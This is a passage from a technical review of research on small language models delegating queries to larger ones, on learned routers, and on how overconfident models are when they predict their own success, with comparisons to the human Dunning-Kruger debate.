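4. If $H$ is above a threshold, send the query to the larger model. Otherwise return the most common answer.

With five replies, $H$ ranges from 0, when all agree, to 2.32, when all differ. The threshold is the average $H$ across the questions that the small model got right in a practice set of 15. In one case the small model answered D, A, B, D and C, giving an $H$ of 1.92. This was above the threshold of 1.34, so the query went to the larger model, which correctly answered B. The small model had given its original answer, D, with almost complete certainty. Word-level uncertainty was close to zero for both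 right and wrong answers in 32 of the 35 combinations of model pair and test.

Mudgal tested seven pairs on five sets of questions. These are the average scores:

| Small model | Larger model | Small model alone | With delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 40.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 25.0% | 43.0% |
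| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | 23.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.0% | 39.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | SmolLM2-1.7B | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemma3-1B | Gemma3-4B | 53.0% | 50.0% |

The method fails with the Gemma pair because the small model gave the same answer nearly every time, even when it was wrong, so the system had no signal to delegate.

The gains elsewhere are hard to interpret, because a capable helper raises the score no matter how the system picks which queries to delegate. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, the SmolLM and Phi pair delegated 80% of the queries to Phi, and the score rose from 20% to 65%. Random delegation at that rate would have matched this result if Phi alone scored about 76%, but Mudgal does not report a score for Phi alone.

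Each test also had only 20 to 50 questions. SmolLM2-360M, which appears in two of the pairs, scored 70% on its own on one test in one run and 40% on the same test in the other. Some small models scored 0% to 8% on that test, where guessing between the two options should give 50%. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in their output. If so, some of the improvement came from larger models formatting their replies properly. The method always used more tokens than the small model alone, typically about 640 per query compared with 2 to 120.

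The Pennsylvania experiments described earlier are better evidence for the general idea. In them, delegating when a model's answers differed from one another worked well in mathematics but not in the simulated shop.

### A chain of models that judge themselves

In DiSRouter, each model either answers the query or outputs "I don't know", which passes the query to the next larger model. A refusal takes 2% to 5% as long as an answer, so DiSRouter takes much less time than a cascade in which every model makes a full attempt.

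Zheng and colleagues trained each of the five Qwen2.5 models separately to do this. They first showed a model examples in which "I don't know" replaced its answers to questions it usually got wrong. Then they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ for a refusal, where $\alpha$ is the importance of saving money. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the reward for refusing is 0.71, so answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of success is above 71%. This is Chow's rule for refusing, and it doesn't estimate how well the next model would do. It suits this chain because the larger Qwen models were better on average on every test used for training.

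The table gives results for the setting that balances accuracy and cost. Zheng and colleagues' random baseline picks each of the five models equally often, which wastes queries on the worst one. The last column gives a stricter baseline, a coin toss between the two models closest to the system in cost.

| System | Average cost | Accuracy | Coin toss at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM | 0.16 | 44% | 51% |
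| FrugalGPT | 0.22 | 63% | 60% |
| DiSRouter | 0.32 | 77% | 67% |
| GraphRouter | 0.46 | 77% | 75% |

GraphRouter is an external router that predicts each model's accuracy and cost from descriptions of the task and the models. It matches DiSRouter's accuracy but costs almost 50% more. On three tests that none of the systems had trained on, DiSRouter beat the coin toss by about seven points, GraphRouter no longer beat it, and FrugalGPT did slightly worse than it.

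Zheng and colleagues built and tuned the competing systems themselves, which usually favours the new method. Their RouteLLM is also a different program from the one Li and colleagues tested. It is a small classifier that tries to pick the smallest model able to answer, whereas Li and colleagues' version chose between two models. This difference may be why RouteLLM did so badly in Zheng and colleagues' test.

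### Do learned routers beat simple rules?

Li and colleagues also tested routers that choose among many models. With 20 small models and 15 tests, picking a model at random scored 48.8% and always using the best single model scored 68.0%. The best learned router, MODEL-SAT, scored 71.9%. Avengers matched that score without training a neural network. It sorts past queries into 64 clusters and sends each new query to the model that did best on that query's cluster.

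A rule that sent each question to the best model for the test it came from would score 73.1%. No router matched this, so the routers may have learned little more than to recognize a question's subject, such as mathematics or medicine. Always choosing a model that answers correctly, when there is one, would score 91.6%.

With larger models, a version of Avengers matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. But several routers did worse than GPT-5 alone, including OpenRouter's commercial one, whose average score was about a quarter lower.

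Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, reached a similar result with 21 routers on five collections of queries. The top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of them was among the simplest possible, a method called nearest neighbours, which looks up the most similar past queries and uses the model that did best on them. The best routers remained 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect choice. (Hybrid LLM came last, but its designers built it for two models.)

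Good routers often chose different models for the same query but had almost the same accuracy, because each succeeded on about as many queries where the other failed. They mostly favoured the strongest model overall. Over half of the shortfall came from hard queries that only a few of the models could answer, although these were a minority in every collection.

More training improved routers only slightly. Lu and colleagues gave eight routers more than ten times as many training queries, a larger text-reading component and full fine-tuning. Accuracy rose by 1.24 points on average, to 69.4%, and the nearest-neighbour method reached the same figure with the extra data but no fine-tuning.

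Comparing routers with a perfect choice of model may be unfair, because with enough models one will often be right by luck. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) therefore separates the improvement a perfect choice would bring from the improvement that tests can show a real router has made. But luck explains only a little of the gap in one of Lu and colleagues' collections. When they counted a model as able to answer a query only if it succeeded in most of ten attempts, about 93% of the gap remained. They suggest that routers need to see part of an attempt, because a query's wording may not reveal what will make it difficult for a particular model.

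### What the weaker model's own judgement adds

Hybrid LLM, RouteLLM and Avengers can save money without the weaker model judging anything. FrugalGPT uses the weaker model's answer, but a separate scorer judges it. These results show how well a separate system can predict success, but they provide very little evidence about whether the weaker model knows its own limits.

Peng and colleagues also tested an untrained method that relies only on the weaker model, which had one billion parameters. It delegates when the two most likely words at the start of the model's answer are close in probability. Averaged over all budgets, its performance gap recovered was 0.50 on general knowledge, 0.46 in mathematics and 0.45 in programming, no better than random delegation, which scores 0.50.

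Training can make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues took 10,000 questions, half of which their 7-billion-parameter model could answer, and compared three ways of predicting whether it could answer each one. A small external classifier was right 56% of the time, a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 71% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model's own decisions to answer or refuse were right 80% of the time.

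The training seems to have improved the models' judgement without making them better at the tasks. Zheng and colleagues gave each model ten tries at every question before and after training. The number of questions a model could solve only after training was less than 1% of the number it could solve before, so the savings came from better decisions about when to refuse.

The comparison still doesn't show that a model has special insight into its own abilities. The external classifiers learned from one marked answer to each of 10,000 questions, while the 7-billion-parameter model learned from repeated attempts at its training questions and then had a further round of reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each question. Some of its nine-point lead over the Llama classifier may come from that extra training.

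## How well do models predict whether they will succeed?

The model that Zheng and colleagues trained predicted its own successes better than two outside classifiers did. Most models have had no such training, but an operator can still ask one how likely it is to succeed. Barkan and colleagues tested these estimates in three experiments on models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Every model was overconfident, but most did somewhat better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

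### One estimate per task

The first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks mentioned earlier, from a collection called BigCodeBench. Each model received a task with instructions not to solve it, but to estimate the chance that it would get the solution right in a single attempt. The prompt included a warning that the model might have to solve the task later, and that failing would then be a very serious mistake. Despite this warning, every model overestimated its success rate.

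Some of the models normally reason in hidden text before they reply, so they could solve the task first and then report their confidence in a finished answer rather than predict whether they would succeed. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4 and the Claude Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5. These models were therefore tested without an ability that users often leave on.

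Within each family, the models were ranked by their average score on four tests of programming, science and general knowledge. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up this ranking, and AUROC seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. But Claude's improvement started from a low level, and most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

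Claude's overconfidence may have fallen partly because newer models solve more tasks while giving the same estimates of their chances. A model that always predicts an 85% chance of success is overconfident by 45 points if it solves 40% of its tasks, and by 25 points if it solves 60%. This can't fully explain the fall, because the Llama and GPT models also became more capable without a similar drop in overconfidence, and repeating the same estimates wouldn't raise AUROC.

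A model's overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models' estimates of their success with their accuracy on a standard set of questions and a hard one. When the estimates came from ratings of the models' own ability, a GPT model's estimate was within half a point of its accuracy on the standard set but 43 points too high on the hard set. A Claude model's estimate went from 8 points too low to 17 points too high. All twelve models overestimated themselves on the hard set. Overconfidence figures are therefore hard to interpret without the model's success rate.

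### Nine contracts

The second experiment is the one described earlier, with programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. To build it, Barkan and colleagues found 271 BigCodeBench tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. There are 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks ($2^9$), and they used all of them, filling each place with a random task of the right kind. (GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later and worked from a slightly adjusted set.)

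Half of the contracts were therefore solvable. Suppose a model believes that it has an 80% chance on a contract when the true chance is 50%. It expects to earn

$$0.8 \times \$1 - 0.2 \times \$1 = \$0.60$$

but on average it earns

$$0.5 \times \$1 - 0.5 \times \$1 = \$0$$

Over nine such contracts, the model's predictions imply a gain of $5.40, but it breaks even. If failure cost two dollars instead of one, its predictions would still imply a gain of 40 cents per contract, but it would lose 50 cents per contract.

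To earn anything, a model has to accept solvable contracts more often than unsolvable ones. Since the two kinds are equally common, the average profit per offer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_s - a_f)$$

where $a_s$ is the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts and $a_f$ the share of unsolvable ones. A model that accepts 90% of the first kind and 70% of the second earns 10 cents per offer. If it becomes choosier and accepts 60% and 30%, it earns 15 cents, even though it now turns down many contracts that it could have completed. Perfect judgement earns 50 cents. Accepting everything earns zero, as does declining everything.

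GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the nine contracts. Its estimates stayed high, it accepted about as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was no better at ranking its tasks by the end, and its average estimate fell only a little. But by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of its offers, as a perfect judge would, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more over time. More capable models generally learned better from experience, except Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model. Several of the smaller models became worse at telling the two kinds of contract apart.

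At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%. The instructions had told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and said that accepting a contract and failing it was a sign of overconfidence.

The test was easier than ordinary work in one respect, because it left out every task that some models could solve and others couldn't. But it resembled real delegation in that a model received results only for the contracts it accepted. A model that had become too cautious would get no evidence of this, just as a weaker model that hands over a task gets no evidence of whether it could have done it alone.

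### Sensible choices from inflated estimates

A model could lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it chooses badly given those estimates. Barkan and colleagues checked in two ways and concluded that the losses came from wrong estimates, and that the choices were roughly rational.

If a model bases its choices on its estimated chance of success, it should accept tasks above some cut-off and decline those below it. The cut-off may depend on how much money the model has made so far, so the analysis used the best cut-off for each level of running profit. For every model, these cut-offs correctly predicted nearly every decision.

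They then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. When a model's estimate is exactly at its cut-off $p$, accepting and declining should be equally attractive to it, so that

$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where $w$ is the profit so far and $u(w)$ is the value that the model places on it. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ fixes the scale, and the cut-offs determine the rest. For example, a model with a cut-off of 70% when its profit is zero has $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3$, or about $-2.33$. Losing a dollar then counts 2.33 times as much as winning one. A model that cared only about expected profit would have a cut-off of 50%. All of the models had higher cut-offs than this, which means that they were risk-averse, though most became less so once they were more than two dollars down.

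The second check is weaker than it looks. It asks whether $u$ rises with profit, as it should for anyone who prefers more money to less. But the equation can be rearranged as

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bigl(u(w) - u(w-1)\bigr)$$

and the fraction is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1. Since the step from $u(0)$ to $u(1)$ is positive by definition, every other step must be positive too, so no model with such cut-offs could have failed.

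That leaves only the consistent cut-offs as evidence, and they have weaknesses too. Models gave the percentage and the decision one after the other in the same reply, which makes it easy to keep them consistent. A model that accepts almost everything will also appear to follow a cut-off, whatever its reasons. Still, the result rules out the explanation that profits were poor because models often stated a low chance of success and accepted anyway.

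It also helps explain why Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell a lot when its estimates fell only slightly, as would happen if many of them were just above a demanding cut-off. Risk aversion partly offset the overconfidence. GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed, so it kept accepting.

### Estimates during a long task

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects that take many steps to fix. Barkan and colleagues ran 499 of the problems with five OpenAI models and five Claude models, and this time they left hidden reasoning on for some of the models. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls (actions such as running a command) per problem. After each call, it estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work.

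They expected the estimates to improve as a model got to know the problem. For most models that didn't happen:

- All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose over the first steps and then fell below where it had started.
- GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, was the only one that became substantially less overconfident.
- AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first step for only four of the ten: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning off.

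The Sonnet models got better and then worse at telling which problems they would solve because they quickly became confident on the problems they went on to solve, but their confidence on the others slowly rose too, until the gap closed. Several of them regained some of this ability when they reviewed the submitted work. The models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others, and some did worse.

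*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern of overconfidence in other long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65%. At both points, the average error within bands of similar confidence almost exactly equaled the overall overestimate, which can only happen if the estimates were too high in practically every band, including the lower-confidence ones.

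### Before, during and after

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, varied the information available to the model judging success. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection in which a fix changes 107 lines across four files on average. A second copy of each model, with its own instructions, then estimated the chance of success. This copy could read files but not run code.

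Before the attempt, this second copy saw the problem and the existing code. At three points during the attempt, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished code change (the patch) and estimated whether it was correct. In another version, it was told to find bugs in the patch before giving its estimate. The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
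|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Afterwards | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Afterwards, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

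Kaddour and colleagues emphasise that Gemini, after attempting the problems, put its chance of success at 77% on average, when its success rate was 22%. Its estimates beforehand were even worse, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to rate one problem as harder than another.

The estimates also have poor Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. GPT-5.2-Codex's best score was 0.31, while guessing its overall success rate of 35% for every problem would score 0.23. Gemini and Claude also scored worse than they would have by always guessing their own success rates, at every stage for which Kaddour and colleagues give a Brier score. However, nobody knows a model's success rate on new work without first grading some of it.

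All three models had a higher AUROC when they predicted success before the attempt than when they simply reviewed the patch, even though they had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from what made the problem hard. For a problem involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the model initially gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk, which was getting the exact name of an internal setting right without being able to look it up. After seeing the finished patch, it judged the logic sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

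This may be right, but the evidence is weak. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the margins of error are very wide. Claude's AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. None of the three differences is statistically significant by itself. The case for the effect is that all three are in the same direction, but if there were no effect, that would still happen by chance a quarter of the time.

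Even at face value, an AUROC of 0.64 doesn't help a delegating system much. If a weaker model solves half its tasks and hands over the half it is least confident about, it hands over about 60% of the tasks it would fail, compared with 50% if it picked at random. This assumes that its confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for the tasks it solves and one for those it fails.

Claude's estimates during the attempt changed a lot but did little to predict success. Its average fell from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate, and its confidence dropped on 97% of the problems. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The drop was slightly larger on the problems it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points). A system that called a stronger model whenever confidence fell sharply would have interrupted nearly every attempt, and successful attempts slightly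 more often than failed ones.

By contrast, the Claude models that Barkan and colleagues tested grew more confident as they worked. The two experiments used different models and problems. Barkan's models also estimated their own chances of success, while in the other experiment a separate copy read the unfinished work and gave the estimates. Half-finished work may look worse to a reader than to the model doing it. That would fit the jump from 17% back up to 61% when Claude saw the patch without the messy steps that led to it, but neither team tested this explanation.

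### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 to 15 points for all three models. Among the patches that failed, the share that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. One of the failed patches was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged the change small and sensible and gave it 85%. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%. Reviewing for bugs cost 52 cents per problem, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

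When estimates are too high, lowering them makes them look better calibrated, even if the reviewer has found no real bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell on good and bad patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the instruction to look for bugs had just made the model less confident overall. A standard statistical correction, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual results, cut the average calibration error to 0.01 without any bug-hunting, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting version.

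That near-perfect 0.01 isn't much use for delegation either, because the correction can't change the order of the estimates, so AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected model is close to Model A in the earlier example, which gave every task the same accurate average and so had no basis for choosing which ones to delegate.

Bug-hunting looks more useful for the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. With so few problems, these differences could still be due to chance ($p = 0.18$ and $p = 0.09$).

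Kaddour and colleagues also combined a model's estimates from before and after the attempt. Taking the lower of the two improved calibration, as expected when estimates start out too high. Taking the higher one made overconfidence worse but gave the best AUROC of any method compared for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.68) and Claude (0.65). An operator who can set a cut-off might reasonably prefer the higher estimate, if the result holds on more than 100 problems.

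Asking several models is a weak safeguard because they can all make the same wrong forecast. Before the attempts, all three models made the same forecast of success or failure on 87% of the problems, and 13% of those shared forecasts were right. With the bug-hunting instruction, they agreed on 44% of the problems, and 38% of the shared forecasts were right.

### What newer models do

Newer models have since replaced all of the ones in these experiments. The most recent models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues published their results in February 2026. By October, the models in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) included Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

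Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's benchmark tests how well models judge time, not whether they can predict success. When asked how long a task would take them, models mostly overestimated, whereas people tend to underestimate. Models' overconfidence about success may therefore not be part of a general optimism.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models that anyone can download, estimate its chance of success before attempting tasks done by typing commands into a computer. It was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on another. These gaps are much smaller than the ones Kaddour and colleagues found, but GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the first set and 62% of the second, so the largest possible gaps were 27 and 38 points.

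None of this says whether newer models are better at ranking their tasks, which matters more for delegation.

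## Are weaker models worse judges of their own limits?

Weaker models usually overestimate themselves by more than stronger ones do. But if two models give the same estimates, the one that succeeds less often is more overconfident. Greater overconfidence therefore doesn't show that weaker models are less likely to delegate, though they have more reason to. Evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether weaker models are also worse at ranking tasks by their chance of success.

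### Three studies that found more overconfidence in weaker models

Suvarna and colleagues tested GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, and two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, on terminal tasks, which are done by typing commands. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The tasks came from TBLite, which has 100, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 harder ones. Each model estimated its success rate from the task description alone. The team averaged five estimates per task and measured the true success rate from up to 32 attempts.

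| Collection | Model | Average estimate | Success rate | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 41 |

(The average estimates come from adding the reported overconfidence to the success rate.) On both collections, the models that solved fewer tasks were more overconfident.

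In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overestimated themselves the most. They argued that this was because judging an answer takes the same skills as producing it. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), a Microsoft study, looked for the same pattern in AI models. It gave six models multiple-choice questions on 37 programming languages, with 90 to 1,000 questions per language, and asked for a confidence score with each answer. Small models such as Mistral 7B and Phi-3 were overconfident, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its results. Overconfidence was also higher in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, where models got more questions wrong.

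Those patterns come from graphs, and the study's statistics add little to them. The team reported the same correlation, 0.775, and the same tiny p-value both across models and across languages. With only six models, that correlation would have a p-value of about 0.07, so the published p-value can only belong to the 37 languages. The correlation relates performance to the difference between two confidence scores. The model stated one, and the team built the other by repeatedly asking the model which of two questions it was more confident of answering. The correlation therefore doesn't measure how overconfidence varies with skill.

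In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four tests, for a total of 24,000 answers, each with a confidence score from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 27.0 |
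| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 72.4 |

The conclusion that poor performers are more overconfident rests mostly on Kimi K2, whose measured accuracy is hard to believe. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where every question has four options and guessing would give 25%, so the scoring program probably failed to recognise many of its answers. Each correct answer that a scoring program misses lowers a model's measured skill and raises its measured overconfidence by the same amount, so scoring errors alone can produce this pattern. Among the other three models, the most accurate wasn't the least overconfident.

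### A gap that skill alone can produce

A weaker model can look like a far worse judge of itself than a stronger one when the two differ only in skill. Suppose two models both state an 80% chance of success on every task, and the stronger solves 70% of the tasks while the weaker solves 30%. The stronger model is overconfident by 10 points and the weaker by 50. Neither model's estimates distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail, so both have an AUROC of 0.5.

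In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions that language models were unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-3.5 reported average confidence of 94% and got 35% right, GPT-4o reported 94% and got 63% right, and o1 reported 95% and got 73% right. GPT-3.5 was much more overconfident than o1, almost entirely because it was less accurate.

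Differences in success rate also account for most of the gap in overconfidence between the two small models on TBLite. Qwen3.5-9B was 16 points more overconfident than Tmax-9B because its success rate was 13 points lower and its average estimate was 3 points higher. The extra training had made Tmax-9B better at the tasks without much changing how well it expected to do. On the harder collection, the difference in estimates accounted for more of the gap, about 7 of the 17 points. GLM-5.2 gave higher estimates than either small model on both collections, and was less overconfident only because it solved many more tasks.

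Suvarna and colleagues also reported Brier scores on TBLite, which were 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. If each model had given every task its own average estimate, the scores would have been 0.21, 0.30 and 0.39, so the Brier scores provide almost no evidence beyond the averages. The estimates may still have been useful for ranking tasks, since a model that ranks its tasks well but exaggerates the differences can get the same score. Qwen3.5-9B rightly gave a low chance, 18%, to one task that it solved once in 32 attempts, but it gave an 88% chance to another that it never solved.

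A measure based on wording has a similar problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often answers that sounded certain were wrong. The rate was 15% for GPT-4o, 39% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But the Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or hesitant, so their rates mostly reflect how often they were wrong overall.

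Skill doesn't fully explain overconfidence, though. Sun and colleagues gave some of their questions to people, who got 66% right and estimated 70%. GPT-4o was about as accurate, but it was overconfident by roughly 30 points, compared with 4 for people. Claude Haiku 4.5 also had lower average confidence than the two Gemini models, although its accuracy fell between theirs.

### Do weaker models rank their tasks less well?

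None of the three studies that found more overconfidence in weaker models reports an AUROC. Ghosh and Panday report the closest measure, the correlation between confidence and correctness. Their rank correlation was 0.16 for Kimi K2, 0.17 for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and only 0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four. The underlying confidence scores are also flawed, because some of those recorded for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro must lie outside the 0 to 100 scale. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores average 86 with a standard deviation of 41, but scores within the scale that have that average can't have a standard deviation above 35.

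Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that weaker models are worse at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. Differences in stated confidence accounted for about 1% of the variation in correctness for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B, and 7% to 8% for GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1 8B. If confidence followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, these percentages would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.56 and 0.66. Accuracy can't fully explain the gap, because Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B were almost equally accurate, at 61% and 63%.

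Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found no such advantage for more accurate models. The study tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions, and measured confidence by the probabilities that each model assigned to the words of its answer. These are the results on TriviaQA, with the last column giving accuracy on the half of the answers in which the model had the most confidence:

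| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 80.1% |

The least accurate model had the highest AUROC and the most accurate had the lowest. On a second set of questions, the models' accuracy ranking was unrelated to their AUROC ranking. Four models of similar size are too few to establish whether weaker models are generally better or worse judges of their own limits.

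Earlier versions of the study reported that confidence became steadily less informative as accuracy rose. Cacioli then discovered that the scoring program rejected correct answers when they appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better scoring, the steady pattern disappeared. Similar errors could distort any comparison of models that write their answers differently, which makes the doubts about Kimi K2's score more serious.

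Size doesn't consistently predict how well a model judges its own limits either. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images. In the Qwen family, the best AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.72 with size, but calibration got worse. In the MedGemma family, AUROC fell slightly with size and calibration improved.

Weaker models look clearly worse when they judge finished work. Suvarna and colleagues gave GLM-5.2, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B the same 32 attempts at each task, all made by Qwen3.5-9B, and had them score each attempt for whether it had succeeded. On TBLite, picking an attempt at random would succeed 42.0% of the time, and picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would succeed 85.0% of the time. The attempts that GLM-5.2 scored highest succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 55.4% for Tmax-9B's top picks and 54.2% for Qwen3.5-9B's.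 On Tmax-9B's attempts, GLM-5.2's picks closed 72% of the gap between random and perfect choice, compared with 23% for Tmax-9B's own picks.

Every model judged the same attempts, so this difference can't be an arithmetic consequence of weaker models producing worse solutions. Poorer judgment is a handicap in a cascade where the weaker model checks its own answers. But choosing the best of several attempts at one task is a different problem from choosing which tasks to delegate, and a model that does the first poorly could still do the second adequately.

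### The same dispute about people

Psychologists have argued for years about how much of the human Dunning–Kruger pattern is a statistical artefact. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) reports that in the 1999 logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter of students got 10 of 20 questions right on average and the top quarter got 17. Both groups guessed about 14. Much like the two models that always state 80%, they gave the same estimate despite very different scores.

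*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) explains how low scorers could overestimate themselves the most without being worse judges of their own ability. People are generally bad at estimating their total score, so their guesses tend towards a similar, somewhat optimistic figure. Luck then exaggerates the pattern. A student who has a bad day gets a low score, which also makes the student's estimate look too high. This is regression to the mean, and researchers can correct for it by measuring skill on one set of questions and overestimation on another.

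McIntosh and colleagues tested 151 people. They used 48 puzzles to measure skill, then gave 90 more and asked for a confidence rating after each. Less skilled people were less confident on average, and their overestimation came overwhelmingly from their low scores. Their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, but less skilled people used the information they had about as efficiently as skilled people did. The team therefore rejected the idea that low scorers have a special deficit in self-assessment.

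A delegating system has to identify which answers are wrong, so ratings that separate right answers from wrong ones poorly are a problem whether the model assesses itself badly or has too little information to assess.

Other work is more favourable to Kruger and Dunning. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, ran two studies, on grammar and logical reasoning, with about 4,000 people each. They compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. In the first, everyone is equally good at telling whether an answer is right, and low scorers overestimate their scores because they expect to do well. In the second, low scorers are also worse at telling whether an answer is right, and this model fitted the results better. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, had reached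 the opposite conclusion from data on intelligence, but Hiller (2023) disputed their analysis in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*.

The common default applies fully to language models, as the 94% and 95% averages show, but regression to the mean hardly applies. When the chance of success is 50%, luck typically moves a score by about 11 points on a test of 20 questions but by only half a point on a test of 10,000. Luck could still matter for the 90 questions on Ceylon, a rare language in the Microsoft study. Faulty scoring is the greater danger in tests of models. Like bad luck, it lowers the score and raises the apparent overestimate together, but asking more questions doesn't remove it.

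### What overconfidence costs, and when a new threshold helps

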